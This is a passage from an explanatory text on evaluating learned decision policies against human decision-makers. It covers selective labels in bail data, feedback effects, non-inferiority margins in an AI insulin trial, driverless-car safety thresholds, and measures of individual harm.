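The New York figures are simulated because of the *selective labels problem*: a court sees how a defendant behaves only if the judge releases them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that a jailed defendant by definition cannot fail to appear. In the notation of *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), the court records

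Y = Z × Y*

where Y* is what the defendant would do if released (1 for misconduct, 0 for none) and Z is 1 if the judge releases them and 0 otherwise. For everyone in jail, Y is zero whatever Y* would have been. Hospitals have the same difficulty with early discharge, since they learn whether it was safe only for the patients whom doctors sent home early.

A simple remedy is to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same age, charge and criminal record. That fails if the judge noticed something that isn't in the file, such as remorse or a gang tattoo. Suppose 200 defendants have identical files. After seeing them in person, the judge releases 100, of whom 20 miss their court date, and jails the other 100. If 50 of the jailed defendants would have missed their court date, releasing all 200 would lead to 70 missed dates, but a researcher who applied the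 released group's 20% rate to everyone would predict 40.

Kleinberg and colleagues got around part of this problem by comparing lenient judges with strict ones. Cases in their data reached judges more or less at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of defendants, including the features that nobody wrote down. A lenient judge releases some people whom a strict judge would have jailed, which puts their behaviour on record. The researchers can then take the lenient judge's released defendants, let the model jail the riskiest of them until it has jailed as many people as the strict judge, and compare the results. With invented numbers, and 1,000 cases each:

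| Who decides | Released | Missed court dates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lenient judge | 900 | 135 |
| Strict judge | 800 | 108 |
| Lenient judge, then the model jails 100 more | 800 | 85 |

Every figure in the last row comes from observed behaviour. The model would jail 100 of the people whom the lenient judge released. Of those 100, 50 missed their court date, so 85 missed dates remain. The model does better than the strict judge at the same jailing rate.

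The method works only if cases are assigned to judges at random and judges affect missed court dates only by releasing or jailing people. The 100 people whom the lenient judge jailed stay in jail, so the last row describes a lenient judge followed by a model. The method therefore also assumes that lenient judges are not unusually good at spotting defendants who will flee. If they are, some of their skill is counted as the model's.

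The method also cannot show what would happen if the model released someone whom even the most lenient judges jailed. For those defendants, Kleinberg and colleagues had to try several assumptions about how much the judges knew that was not in the files. A policy that jails 41.9% fewer people must release many defendants whom judges jailed, so its claimed benefits depend more on unobserved behaviour than the benefits of a policy that only jails extra people.

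### Aims that the model leaves out

Judges may also care about outcomes that the model does not predict. A judge might release a defendant despite a fairly high risk that he will miss court, because his children depend on his wages. If he then misses his court date, the comparison counts the decision as a mistake, even though the judge may have understood the risk and thought it worth taking.

Kleinberg and colleagues checked some of the aims that judges were likely to have. The gains held up after they allowed for defendants' jobs and marital status. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the model could achieve this while reducing racial disparities. These checks are reassuring about the aims that the researchers thought of and had data on, but they can't cover other aims that judges may have had.

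Some of the judges' other aims may not deserve protection. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) studies bail judges who face partisan elections. Just before an election, those judges became much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Soon afterwards they went back to normal, and misconduct before trial barely changed. A policy should not be faulted for doing less than judges do to get them re-elected. A reviewer therefore has to ask which of the judges' aims the court endorses, because this cannot be inferred from the judges' past decisions.

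### What later studies found

Later work supports replacing judges' decisions in some cases, but not necessarily in all. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) developed a test for whether decision-makers make systematic prediction mistakes given the information they have. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that this test, applied to the New York data with weaker assumptions about what judges want, suggests that at least 20% of judges make such mistakes. Using a model only where those mistakes occur is better than leaving every case to the judges, but using it for every case could be better or worse, depending on how one weighs misconduct against jail.

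*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and that most of these overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. These judges seem to have made good use of information the algorithm lacked, while weaker judges reacted to details that predict little, such as an out-of-state address. The study included only 62 judges, so the successful group is about six people.

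Evidence from a live trial is less favourable to algorithms. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) examines bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge either imposes cash bail or releases the defendant on a signature bond, which requires no deposit. In randomly chosen hearings, the judge also saw a recommendation based on the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a score calculated from the defendant's age and criminal history. The published analysis covers 1,891 cases, about 40% of those in the trial.

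Randomisation makes it possible to compare decisions despite selective labels. Suppose that in each group of 1,000 defendants, some unknown number would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Because the groups are assigned at random, that number should be about the same in both. If the judge releases 600 such people without the score and 620 with it, showing the judge the score has spared 20 people unnecessary bail, whatever the unknown total is. In the trial, seeing the score did not significantly change the judge's accuracy.

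Comparing the judge with the score alone is harder, because the score never decided a case. Nobody knows how defendants would have behaved on a signature bond when the score favoured one but the judge required cash bail. These defendants made up 9.4% of cases in the group where the judge decided unaided. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculated the best and worst results that the data allow. Even with this uncertainty, the score alone would have imposed substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the judge. It would have required cash bail in 36.5% of that group's cases, compared with the judge's 25.2%, generally with no significant reduction in the number of people wrongly released without it.

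This does not refute the New York result. The PSA is a simple points system, while Kleinberg and colleagues trained a more flexible model on local data and never tried it on live cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested the language model Llama 3, which was also harsher than the judge, but it is far weaker than the models of 2026. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the evidence comparing humans with algorithms mixed, and warn that results may depend on the particular tool. They also note that in practice a human still makes the final decision, so none of this evidence comes from courts that have handed bail decisions over to an algorithm.

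More data of the same kind won't fully solve the problem. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* reports that when judges act on information missing from the records, the data can only narrow the answer to a range. To get a single figure, researchers have to assume that judges released at least some defendants of every kind and that, among defendants with identical files, release was unrelated to how they would behave. The second assumption fails if judges respond to a gang tattoo that isn't in the file but helps predict behavior.

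### Effects outside the measured outcome

All these comparisons hold the surrounding world fixed, but a policy that makes thousands of decisions changes the people and institutions around it. Gilbert and colleagues distinguish three kinds of feedback, which they illustrate with a thermostat. When the thermostat turns on the furnace because the room is cold, that is *control feedback*, in which the action responds to the latest measurement. A smart thermostat that adjusts its settings after a winter of use adds *behavioural feedback*, because past results change the rule. *Exogenous feedback* happens outside the system as its designers defined it, as when the household starts wearing lighter clothes, which changes what temperature feels comfortable.

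An insulin policy adjusts tonight's dose to this evening's reading, and its developers may retrain it on last year's patients. Nurses who trust the policy might also check on patients less often, which would make an undetected drop in blood sugar more dangerous than it was when the developers measured the policy's safety.

Behavioural feedback makes selective labels worse. If a bail policy wrongly treats some group as dangerous and jails all its members, no record will show that they would have turned up in court, so retraining on the policy's own results won't correct the mistake. Zhao describes a similar loop in health services, where giving a group fewer resources reduces the observed benefit, which then seems to justify giving it even less.

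Exogenous feedback is harder to anticipate. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2022) gives the example of a news recommender rewarded for clicks. Its designers treat the supply of articles as fixed, but editors respond to the recommender by writing clickbait headlines. A designer can also shift a burden onto other people by leaving information out of the system's inputs. If a self-driving car's sensors cover only the road surface, pedestrians have to take more responsibility for staying out of its way, and a reward based on the passenger's journey will not reflect that burden.

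Bail decisions provide direct evidence of such an effect. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* uses a natural experiment in which judges received explicit recommendations in only some cases. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient bail decisions 30–40% more common. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), an account of this research in Kentucky, stresses that the judges' decisions changed even though the algorithm's predictions had not. A study of the algorithm's predictive accuracy would therefore have missed the effect. Albright suggests that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. Presumably it is easier to defend releasing someone who goes on to commit a crime if the official advice was to release them.

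### Reward Reports

Gilbert and colleagues propose that developers write a *Reward Report* for each system before release and keep it updated. The report describes what the system optimises and why, whereas model cards and datasheets describe a trained model or a dataset. It covers the system's goals and known ways of failing, the people it affects and how they can seek redress, the technical design, the tests, and a plan for maintenance. Designers should also list the rewards they considered and rejected. A reviewer of the discharge policy could then see whether anyone had thought about deaths at home.

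The maintenance plan states how often the developers will review the system and which events require an earlier update, and a change log records what they changed. Exogenous feedback is by definition hard for a designer to predict, so a report written only before release would miss much of it. If nurses did begin checking patients less often, the hospital could add that to the report and reconsider whether time in range was still an adequate measure.

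The weakness is that developers would be documenting their own choices, and a company has little reason to draw attention to an outcome that makes its product look bad. Partly for this reason, Gilbert and colleagues want outside oversight of safety-critical systems. Their published examples are a film recommender, a game-playing system and a hypothetical policy for merging traffic. None comes from a hospital or a court, where people would disagree much more sharply about the right outcome.

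### Checking the ranking under other weights

When a policy is said to "perform as well as people", a reviewer can start by asking what the outcome was, who chose it and what it omits. For the New York model, the outcome was mainly missed court dates. The researchers chose it based on what judges there are supposed to consider. It omits how police, prosecutors and judges would respond once the model was in use.

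The reviewer should then check whether the policy still beats people after a reasonable change in the weights. Suppose that over 1,000 patient-days, doctors have 340 days of high glucose and 8 dangerous lows, while a policy has 300 high days and 12 lows. If one low is as bad as w high days, the total harm is

doctors: 340 + 8w  policy: 300 + 12w

The policy is better if w is below 10 and worse if it is above 10. If the ward's clinicians and patients choose values between 3 and 8, the policy is better by all of their values. If their values run from 5 to 20, the policy is better by some and worse by others, so the data cannot establish whether it is better overall, and a company that reports the result only for w = 5 has hidden the disagreement. Zhao argues that every study should include this kind of check as a main analysis, and that if small changes in the weights lead to very different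 policies, the specification has a problem and the researchers cannot yet say which policy is best.

Ben-Michael and colleagues ran this check on the Wisconsin trial by varying the weight on unnecessary cash bail, meaning how bad it is compared with wrongly releasing someone on a signature bond, from 0.01 to 100. The score alone was never clearly better than the judge. The judge was clearly better at weights of at least 1.63 for missed court dates and above 0.35 for new violent crime. Below those values, the data do not show which is better, so the trial gives no answer to someone who thinks failing to prevent a violent crime is ten times as bad as unnecessary bail (a weight of 0.1). A court should therefore agree on a reasonable range of weights before it sees the results, because afterwards each side can pick the weights that suit it.

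## How much worse or better counts as a pass

A trial can only estimate the difference between a policy and its comparator, with a range of uncertainty around the estimate. So besides choosing which doctors and which outcome to compare, someone has to decide beforehand where that range must fall for the policy to pass.

### Superiority, equivalence and non-inferiority

Let d be the true difference in performance, the new policy's minus current practice's, so a positive d favours the policy. Researchers estimate d and calculate a 95% confidence interval around it, using a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated trials. They also choose a null hypothesis, which is the claim that stands unless the data contradict it. With m as the margin, the three kinds of trial are:

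| Claim | Null hypothesis | Alternative | Where the interval must lie |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superiority | d ≤ 0 | d > 0 | Wholly above 0 |
| Equivalence | d ≤ −m or d ≥ m | −m < d < m | Wholly between −m and m |
| Non-inferiority | d ≤ −m | d > −m | Wholly above −m |

Makers of generic drugs use equivalence trials because a copy that is stronger than the original is also a problem. An insulin policy that does better than expected is not a problem, so it can be tested with a non-inferiority trial, which uses only the lower end of the interval. Lambert's rule requires a claim of non-inferiority once somebody supplies m. The null hypothesis is that the policy is unacceptably worse, so the burden of proof is on the policy.

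A superiority trial that finds "no significant difference" does not meet that burden. Suppose a ward tests a policy on ten patients while its doctors treat another ten, and both groups average 75% of the day with their glucose in the target range. Because patients vary a lot, the confidence interval for the difference might run from −15 to +15 percentage points. The difference is not significant, but the policy could still be reducing patients' time in range by about three and a half hours a day. Smaller trials are more likely to miss a real difference.

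In a very large trial, by contrast, a new treatment can be both non-inferior and inferior. *Through the looking glass* (Schumi and Wittes, 2011) describes a trial with a margin of 3 whose whole confidence interval lies between −3 and 0. The treatment is non-inferior because the loss is smaller than the margin, but it is also inferior because the interval excludes 0. "Non-inferior" therefore means only that any loss is within a limit someone agreed to accept in advance.

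### An insulin trial against senior doctors

The randomised trial by Ying and colleagues shows how much a pass depends on the margin. They enrolled 149 adults with poorly controlled type 2 diabetes at three Chinese hospitals. An AI system recommended insulin doses for 75 of them, and three senior endocrinologists set the doses for the other 74. The endocrinologists were a demanding comparator because each had more than ten years' experience. They were also among the paper's authors.

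The main outcome was the share of time over five days that a patient's glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL (about 3.9 to 10 mmol/L). A sensor recorded glucose, but the doctors did not use its readings to choose doses. Patients in the AI group spent 76.4% of the time in range, compared with 73.6% in the doctors' group. The estimated difference was 2.7 percentage points, with an interval from −2.7 to 8.0. The researchers had set a margin of 6 percentage points in advance.

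| Claim | Requirement | Result with an interval of −2.7 to 8.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-inferiority, margin of 6 | Wholly above −6 | Pass |
| Superiority | Wholly above 0 | Fail |
| Equivalence, margin of 6 | Between −6 and 6 | Fail, because the system may be up to 8 points better |
| Non-inferiority, margin of 2 | Wholly above −2 | Fail |

Six points is 86 minutes a day. The trial's result was better than this margin required, since its interval excludes losses of more than 2.7 points, or about 39 minutes. But that would not settle the question for a patient who thought losing half an hour a day mattered. Ying and colleagues cite earlier studies for the average and spread they expected, but give no clinical reason for choosing six points.

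A stricter margin requires more patients because the number needed grows with 1/m², where m is the margin. The trial's planning assumptions called for 142 patients, but a 2-point margin would have required about 1,280 under the same assumptions. Patients also varied more than the researchers had expected, so even if the two groups had achieved the same result, the interval would have run from roughly −5.4 to 5.4, and the system would only just have passed.

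The trial tested decision support, not replacement. Endocrinologists chose each patient's type of insulin regimen beforehand, and doctors could decline recommendations, though they adopted 752 of the 760 (98.9%). The eight they did not adopt were too few to change the average time in range for 75 patients much, so that result might well have been similar without the doctors. We can't conclude the same about safety, because a single dose that is ten times too high can kill, and nobody knows what the eight would have done.

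The trial evidence is also not specific to reinforcement learning (RL). Ying and colleagues describe a system built with machine learning from electronic health records and never mention RL. The review *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* also calls the system "machine learning-driven". The system is a learned policy, but the trial cannot show whether learning from reward produces better doses than other ways of training.

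### Where a margin comes from

Drug researchers usually start by estimating the existing treatment's benefit. They pool earlier trials that compared it with a placebo and use the cautious end of the resulting interval. They then set the margin so that the new treatment keeps a meaningful part of that benefit, typically at least half under US guidance, according to *Study Design Considerations for the Evaluation of Pancreatic Enzyme Replacement Therapy*. Clinicians can also set a margin by judging the largest loss that patients would accept. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* explains that researchers should use the narrower of the two margins, but might set wide ones to avoid the time and cost of very large trials.

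This method is hard to apply to human decision-makers because hospitals don't randomly assign patients to have no doctor. Without a baseline like that, a margin can be larger than the whole benefit of current practice. The Chinese doctors who screened couples before pregnancy caught only about two percentage points more of the problems than random flagging would have, so a margin that preserved half of that benefit would be one point. With a margin of five points, a policy worse than chance could pass a large enough trial.

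Running a trial carelessly also makes a pass easier. Schumi and Wittes imagine a randomisation error that gives half of each group the new treatment and half the old. The two groups will then have similar results however bad the new treatment is, and it will probably pass as non-inferior. Even if only 10% of participants cross over to the other group's treatment, the chance of wrongly declaring non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to 8–10%, according to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*.

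In a trial of a learned policy, the difference between the groups is similarly diluted whenever doctors substitute their own doses for the policy's, or when doctors in the control group look at its recommendations. Regulators therefore want two analyses, one that counts every patient in the group they were assigned to and one limited to patients who received the assigned treatment. Ying and colleagues did both and got consistent results. The doctors in their trial changed so few doses that dilution is a minor worry.

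### Harms too rare to appear in a trial

No patient in either group of that trial had severe hypoglycaemia, meaning glucose below 40 mg/dL or an episode that required another person's help. That sounds conclusive but isn't. If each patient's true risk is p, the chance of seeing no event among n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest risk that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time is the solution to

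(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For the 75 patients in the AI group, the limit is 3/75, or 4%. The trial is therefore compatible with a system that causes a severe low in one patient in 25 over five days. The same limit applies to the doctors' 74 patients, so the trial cannot show which group was safer. Bringing the limit down to one in 1,000 would take 3,000 patients without a single event.

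Successive doses for the same patient are not independent tests, and doctors had checked all 760 recommendations, so counting recommendations instead of the 75 patients does not justify lowering the limit to about 0.4% per recommendation. Even a rate of 0.4% would mean 40 severe lows a year in a hospital where the system set 10,000 doses a year.

The review found no increase in severe hypoglycaemia across seven randomised trials of AI insulin systems, but it noted that the trials were small and short. One had only six participants, and a trial of that size would have a 5% chance of missing a harm that affects 39% of users.

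A margin on one outcome does not limit harm on another. Ying and colleagues set a margin only for time in range and treated the other outcomes, including time with low glucose, as exploratory. A hospital that wants to limit severely low glucose has to set a separate limit for it and run a trial large enough to check that limit.

### Small losses that add up

Losses that are acceptable one at a time can add up to an unacceptable loss, a problem statisticians call *biocreep*. Suppose a ward's doctors keep patients in range 74% of the time, and each new version of a policy is truly 3 points worse than whatever it replaces. Every version could pass a 6-point margin in a large enough trial against its predecessor. After five versions, patients would be in range 59% of the time, a loss of 3.6 hours a day.

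Software is especially prone to this gradual decline because developers can update a program far more easily than a drug. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated the problem with a diagnostic program, measuring the share of ill patients it flagged and the share of healthy patients it cleared. An update could pass if it improved one measure and lost no more than 5 percentage points on the other. Each update the simulated manufacturer proposed lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, with the two measures alternating between updates. Every pair of updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points, although each update seemed a reasonable trade.

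When the approval rule compared an update only with the version then in use, both measures ended well below where they had started. Comparing every update with the original version lets a program that has improved slide back to its original level. That rule did worst in a second simulation, where the proposed updates alternately improved and deteriorated. The remedy was to compare each update with every version approved so far and to limit the total chance of a wrong approval across the series of tests. This controlled the decline and still let most useful updates through, although comparing only with the version in use gave the best average performance in the second simulation. These results assume that the patients stay the same, but they would change over many years.

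*A victim of its own progress*, a paper on migraine drugs, recommends basing margins partly on the original evidence for the reference drug. For an insulin policy, the equivalent is the doctors' performance before the policy took over, which is another reason for the hospital to record that performance.

### The dispute over driverless cars

So far m has been a loss that somebody agrees to accept. A regulator could instead demand a gain:

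V(new policy) ≥ V(current practice) + s

where s is the required advantage over people. In the debate over driverless cars, the argument is mostly about the size of s.

*The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, argues for requiring only a small safety improvement over human drivers. They compared releasing driverless cars that are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting for cars that are 75% or 90% safer. Their main reasons for not waiting are that people will keep dying in ordinary crashes in the meantime, and that driverless cars improve mainly by driving, so holding them back also delays the improvement.

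RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 scenarios in its model. In the first, cars that are 10% safer go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035 and account for 80% of miles driven after 40 years. They save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In the second, only nearly perfect cars may be sold, and they arrive in 2040. They reach 80% of miles driven sooner, after 30 years, but save only 580,000 lives by 2070. Waiting did not lead to fewer deaths over the long term in any scenario. The two policies had similar results only if cars improved quickly without being widely used, which Kalra and Groves thought implausible.

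That premise looks weaker now. Waymo achieved its 82% reduction in injury crashes with a few thousand cars, without mass adoption. However, its cars still learned on public roads, and RAND counted deaths, not injuries. Waymo's experience supports a third option: a regulator allows a limited fleet and lets it expand as the evidence grows.

Critics also object to the options the model compares. *Selling AI* (Bailey and Erickson, 2019) argues that claims about lives saved steer the debate away from other ways of making roads safer. The model accounts for ordinary cars becoming safer over time, but it compares release dates for driverless cars, so it can't show whether the same effort spent on street design would save more people. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warns that manufacturers might make their cars only as safe as the rules require.

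Small advantages are also hard to verify. Suppose driverless cars cause 10% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers. To have a good chance of proving that they are safer at all, they would have to drive as many miles as human drivers do for every 760 or so deaths they cause. Americans drove that far in roughly a week in 2016, when about 37,000 people died on US roads, and a test fleet could not come close. If the cars prevent 90% of deaths, they need only drive far enough that human drivers would have caused about six. A regulator who requires proof before wide release will therefore in practice admit only cars with a large advantage, whatever the official threshold. Kalra acknowledged that there was no accepted way to tell when cars had reached a given level of safety.

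Another argument for requiring a wide advantage is that the public expects more of machines. Kalra accepts part of this argument, because a backlash against one crash could halt the industry and lead to the most deaths. Kalra therefore thinks the right threshold is probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. (RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse had co-founded a company developing driverless vehicles and said that this had no influence on the work.) The argument depends on public reaction, so it would lose its force if people came to tolerate machine errors as they tolerate human ones.

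### Errors shared by every copy

A better reason for caution is that copies of a policy make the same mistakes, as Waymo's cars did at the construction closure. Suppose 1,000 wards each have a one in 1,000 chance per year of a doctor making a fatal dosing error. On average, one patient a year will die. Now suppose one policy runs all 1,000 wards and has a one in 1,000 chance per year of getting a faulty update that kills a patient on every ward. The average is still one death a year, but the deaths come 1,000 at a time, possibly after centuries without one.

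Doctors and the policy cause equal harm on average, but five years of records would probably include about five deaths caused by doctors and none caused by the policy. The rule of three would mislead here because it treats patients as independent tests, and results from thousands of patients dosed by the same version are weak evidence of how safe the next update will be.

Requiring a larger advantage does not solve this, because the policy in the example has a spotless record up to the disaster and would pass even a test requiring 90% fewer deaths. Installing each update on a few wards first would protect patients much better. A shared fault can also at least be corrected everywhere once somebody finds it.

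Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on driverless car safety for about 30 years, similarly objects to relying on one number. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines that driverless cars cut annual US road deaths from 40,000 to 10,000, but that every victim is a child on a school crossing, hit by a speeding car that ran a red light. Hardly anyone would accept these cars, even though they are 75% safer on average. Koopman would instead require a fleet to do no worse than human drivers overall, put no identifiable group at substantially greater risk and obey traffic law as a reasonable driver would, among other things. Exceeding one requirement cannot make up for failing another. Once the cars meet all of them, Koopman sees no reason to wait for perfection.

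### Keeping quality, violations and cost apart

A criterion of this kind needs a precise form. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, give one for a customer-service system that handles refunds, late orders and similar problems for a food-delivery company. A new policy may replace the incumbent if, in every context c,

Q(new, c) ≥ Q(old, c) − δ

H(new, c) ≤ H(old, c)

K(new) < K(old)

Q is the quality of service and δ is a non-inferiority margin. H is the rate of hard violations, such as prohibited actions, and has no margin. K is the average cost per interaction. It must fall, but even a large saving cannot offset a violation. A context is a set of business rules, tools and instructions. On an insulin ward, the contexts might be kinds of patient, such as those with kidney failure.

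In this case, the company trained a smaller model to replace the incumbent, OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The results therefore don't show whether software matches human staff, although the criterion would work equally well if the incumbents were people.

In practice, Jiang and colleagues used a looser test to decide whether to promote each new version of their model. They averaged the percentage of simulated cases passed and the percentage in which inspectors confirmed no fault, and required that the average not fall, so a gain on one score could offset a loss on the other. The fifth update passed 94.1% of simulated cases, down from 95.2% for the previous version, but the share with confirmed faults fell from 4.1% to 2.0%, so the average rose. A simulated case can fail because the model took a forbidden action or because it didn't solve the customer's problem, so the simulation score combines violations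 and quality, which the formal criterion separates. Promotion also required an online comparison with GPT-5.4 and a person's approval.

In that online comparison, customer satisfaction was 1.7 points higher with the new model than with GPT-5.4 (p = 0.47). Jiang and colleagues call this parity, but they report no test against a margin, and finding no significant difference is not a substitute for one. The difference and p-value imply a confidence interval from about −3 to +6.4 points, so the new model would pass with a margin of 4 points and fail with a margin of 2.

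Requiring a pass "in every context" also makes the criterion much harder to satisfy, because each added context is another chance to fail by bad luck. If a policy is as good as the incumbent in ten contexts, and each test has an 80% chance of showing this, the policy will pass all ten only about 11% of the time. Satisfaction with the new model was 3.3 points lower than with GPT-5.4 for refunds and compensation, but there were too few ratings to tell whether the gap was real. A hospital could run larger trials in each context, or it could let the policy decide only for the kinds of patient where it has passed and leave the others to the doctors.

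## What it means to be no worse for each individual

A policy that passes for patients with kidney failure passes only on average, so some of those patients may still do worse than they would have under the ward's doctors. Lambert's rule requires that performance not fall "at an individual level". How much a hospital must check beyond the group average depends on how strictly it interprets that phrase.

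### Three standards

Suppose a ward's doctors bring glucose under control in 80% of patients and a learned policy would do so in 85%. The policy meets an *average standard*, which requires that the average outcome per person served not get worse. A *group standard* also requires that the average not get worse in any group the hospital can identify beforehand. The policy would violate this standard if the success rate among patients with kidney failure dropped from 80% to 70%. An *individual standard* requires that no person do worse than they would have done under current practice. The policy would violate it if even one patient's glucose stayed uncontrolled when the doctors would have controlled it.

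*The Concept of Harm in Medical Ethics* distinguishes three accounts of harm. On a counterfactual account, people are harmed if they are worse off than they would otherwise have been, on a temporal account if they are worse off than before, and on a non-comparative account if they are simply badly off. Suppose a patient arrives with a mean glucose of 11 mmol/L, and the policy brings it down to 10, but the doctors would have reached 8.6. She is harmed on the counterfactual account but not on the temporal one. Lambert's comparison with current practice points to the counterfactual account, since the other two ignore what the doctors would have achieved.

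### Potential outcomes and the fraction negatively affected

Statisticians describe a patient by two *potential outcomes*. Y(0) is what would happen if the doctors chose her doses, and Y(1) is what would happen if the policy did. Each outcome is either 1 for success or 0 for failure, so there are four kinds of patient.

| Y(0), doctors decide | Y(1), policy decides | Effect of the switch |
| --- | --- | --- |
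| 1 | 1 | None |
| 0 | 1 | Helped |
| 1 | 0 | Harmed |
| 0 | 0 | None |

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, calls the share of people in the third row the *fraction negatively affected*:

FNA = P(Y(0) = 1 and Y(1) = 0)

The average effect of the switch is the share of patients it helps minus the share it harms. A rise in the rate of good outcomes from 80% to 85% could mean that the policy helps 5 patients in 100 and harms none, or that it helps 20 and harms 15.

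A randomised trial cannot distinguish between these cases, however large it is. Each patient gets either the doctors' doses or the policy's, so researchers see only one of her two potential outcomes. When a patient on the policy does badly, they don't know whether she would have done well under the doctors. A perfect trial would establish that the two success rates are 80% and 85%, but the fraction negatively affected depends on how each patient's outcome under the doctors pairs with her outcome under the policy. Giving the same patient a week of each wouldn't reveal both outcomes without further assumptions, because her condition changes in the meantime.

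The two rates do set limits. Writing p₀ for the success rate under the doctors and p₁ for the rate under the policy,

max(p₀ − p₁, 0) ≤ FNA ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁)

Anyone harmed must be among the 80% who succeed under the doctors and also among the 15% who fail under the policy, so at most 15% are harmed. The share harmed could be as low as zero because the success rate rises from 80% to 85%. If it fell from 85% to 80%, at least 5% would be harmed.

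These are the tightest limits that the two overall rates allow. Kallus shows that information about patients can narrow them, by calculating the limits within each group and then averaging over the groups. Here are two wards where success rises from 80% to 85%:

| Ward | Group | Success under doctors | Success under policy | Share of the group harmed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Half of patients | 60% | 100% | 0% |
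| A | The other half | 100% | 70% | 30% |
| B | Four fifths of patients | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| B | The other fifth | 0% | 25% | 0% |

Exactly 15% of all patients are harmed on ward A, and none are harmed on ward B. These figures are exact because, in every group, one of the two options always succeeds or always fails. Kallus proves that data can determine the exact fraction harmed by a full switch only in this situation. On a more realistic ward, the success rate might rise from 70% to 90% for half the patients and fall from 90% to 80% for the other half. The overall success rates are the same as before, but the fraction harmed could be anywhere from 5% to 15%.

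If the hospital can tell the two halves of ward A apart, it can give the first half to the policy and leave the second with the doctors, and everyone succeeds. Finding out which patients would do worse under the policy is therefore useful even to a hospital that cares only about its average outcome.

But the fraction counts only final results, and a person may lose by one route and gain by another. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) divides the harm between a direct path and an indirect one. In one of its constructed examples, each path harms half the population, yet nobody ends up worse off overall because the other path makes up for it. Similarly, an insulin policy might choose better doses but lead nurses to check patients less often. A hospital that looked only at the overall result would miss the chance to keep the better doses and restore the checks.

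### What an assumption about correlation adds

Patients who are very ill tend to do badly whoever treats them, so the two potential outcomes probably go together. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes*, use this to narrow the range. They show that the fraction negatively affected depends on the two success rates and on one further number, the correlation ρ between the potential outcomes:

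FNA = p₀(1 − p₁) − ρ√(p₀(1 − p₀)p₁(1 − p₁))

For the ward that goes from 80% to 85%, the share of patients harmed is about 12% minus 14.3% times the correlation ρ. The policy harms 12% of patients if ρ is zero, about 5% if it is 0.5, and none only if it reaches about 0.84. A doctor who is confident that ρ lies between 0 and 0.5 must therefore accept that the policy harms between 5% and 12% of patients, even though it raises the average. No trial can measure ρ, so this narrower range depends on the doctor's judgment.

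*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) builds an assumption of this kind into training. In its opening example, four patients each get surgery or medication at two points in time. Choosing surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 18 + 12 = 30, but at each point it leaves two of the four patients worse off than medication would have, a harm rate of 1/2. Choosing surgery first and medication second lowers the total to 18 + 11 = 29 and the harm rate to 1/4.

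To make a policy prefer the second plan, Li and colleagues subtract a penalty from the reward:

penalised reward = outcome − β × harm rate

The harm rate is the estimated share of similar patients who would do worse than under a reference action, and β is the weight the policy gives it. At the second point in the example, surgery gains an average of 0.25 per patient over medication and has a harm rate of 1/2, so the policy switches to medication once β is above 0.5. Someone has to choose β, just as someone had to choose the reward. The choice of reference also matters, because the method counts only losses relative to medication. It does not count the loss to patients who would have done better with surgery, and there is at least one such patient because surgery has the higher total at that point.

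Estimating the harm rate requires the correlation again. Li and colleagues use a *copula*, a formula that combines two separate distributions into a joint one once somebody supplies ρ. Suppose an insulin policy raises average time in range by 3 percentage points, and that time in range varies between patients with a standard deviation of 15 points under either the doctors or the policy. With the commonest copula, the estimated share of patients who do worse would be:

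| Assumed correlation | Share who do worse under the policy |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 44% |
| 0.9 | 33% |
| 0.99 | 8% |

The records would look the same in all three cases. Li and colleagues acknowledge that data cannot identify the correlation and recommend trying a range of values. Their method reduced harm in simulations while keeping outcomes relatively high. They also applied it to records of HIV treatment, but the harm rate there is an estimate that depends on the assumed correlation.

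### Refugees and jobs

*Matchings, Predictions and Counterfactual Harm in Refugee Resettlement Processes* (Lee, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) studies an algorithm that a large US resettlement agency already uses. The algorithm sends refugees to places where it predicts they will find work. Lee and colleagues use the earlier placement policy as the reference, and call the algorithm harmful to a group of arrivals if fewer of them would have found jobs under its placements than under that policy.

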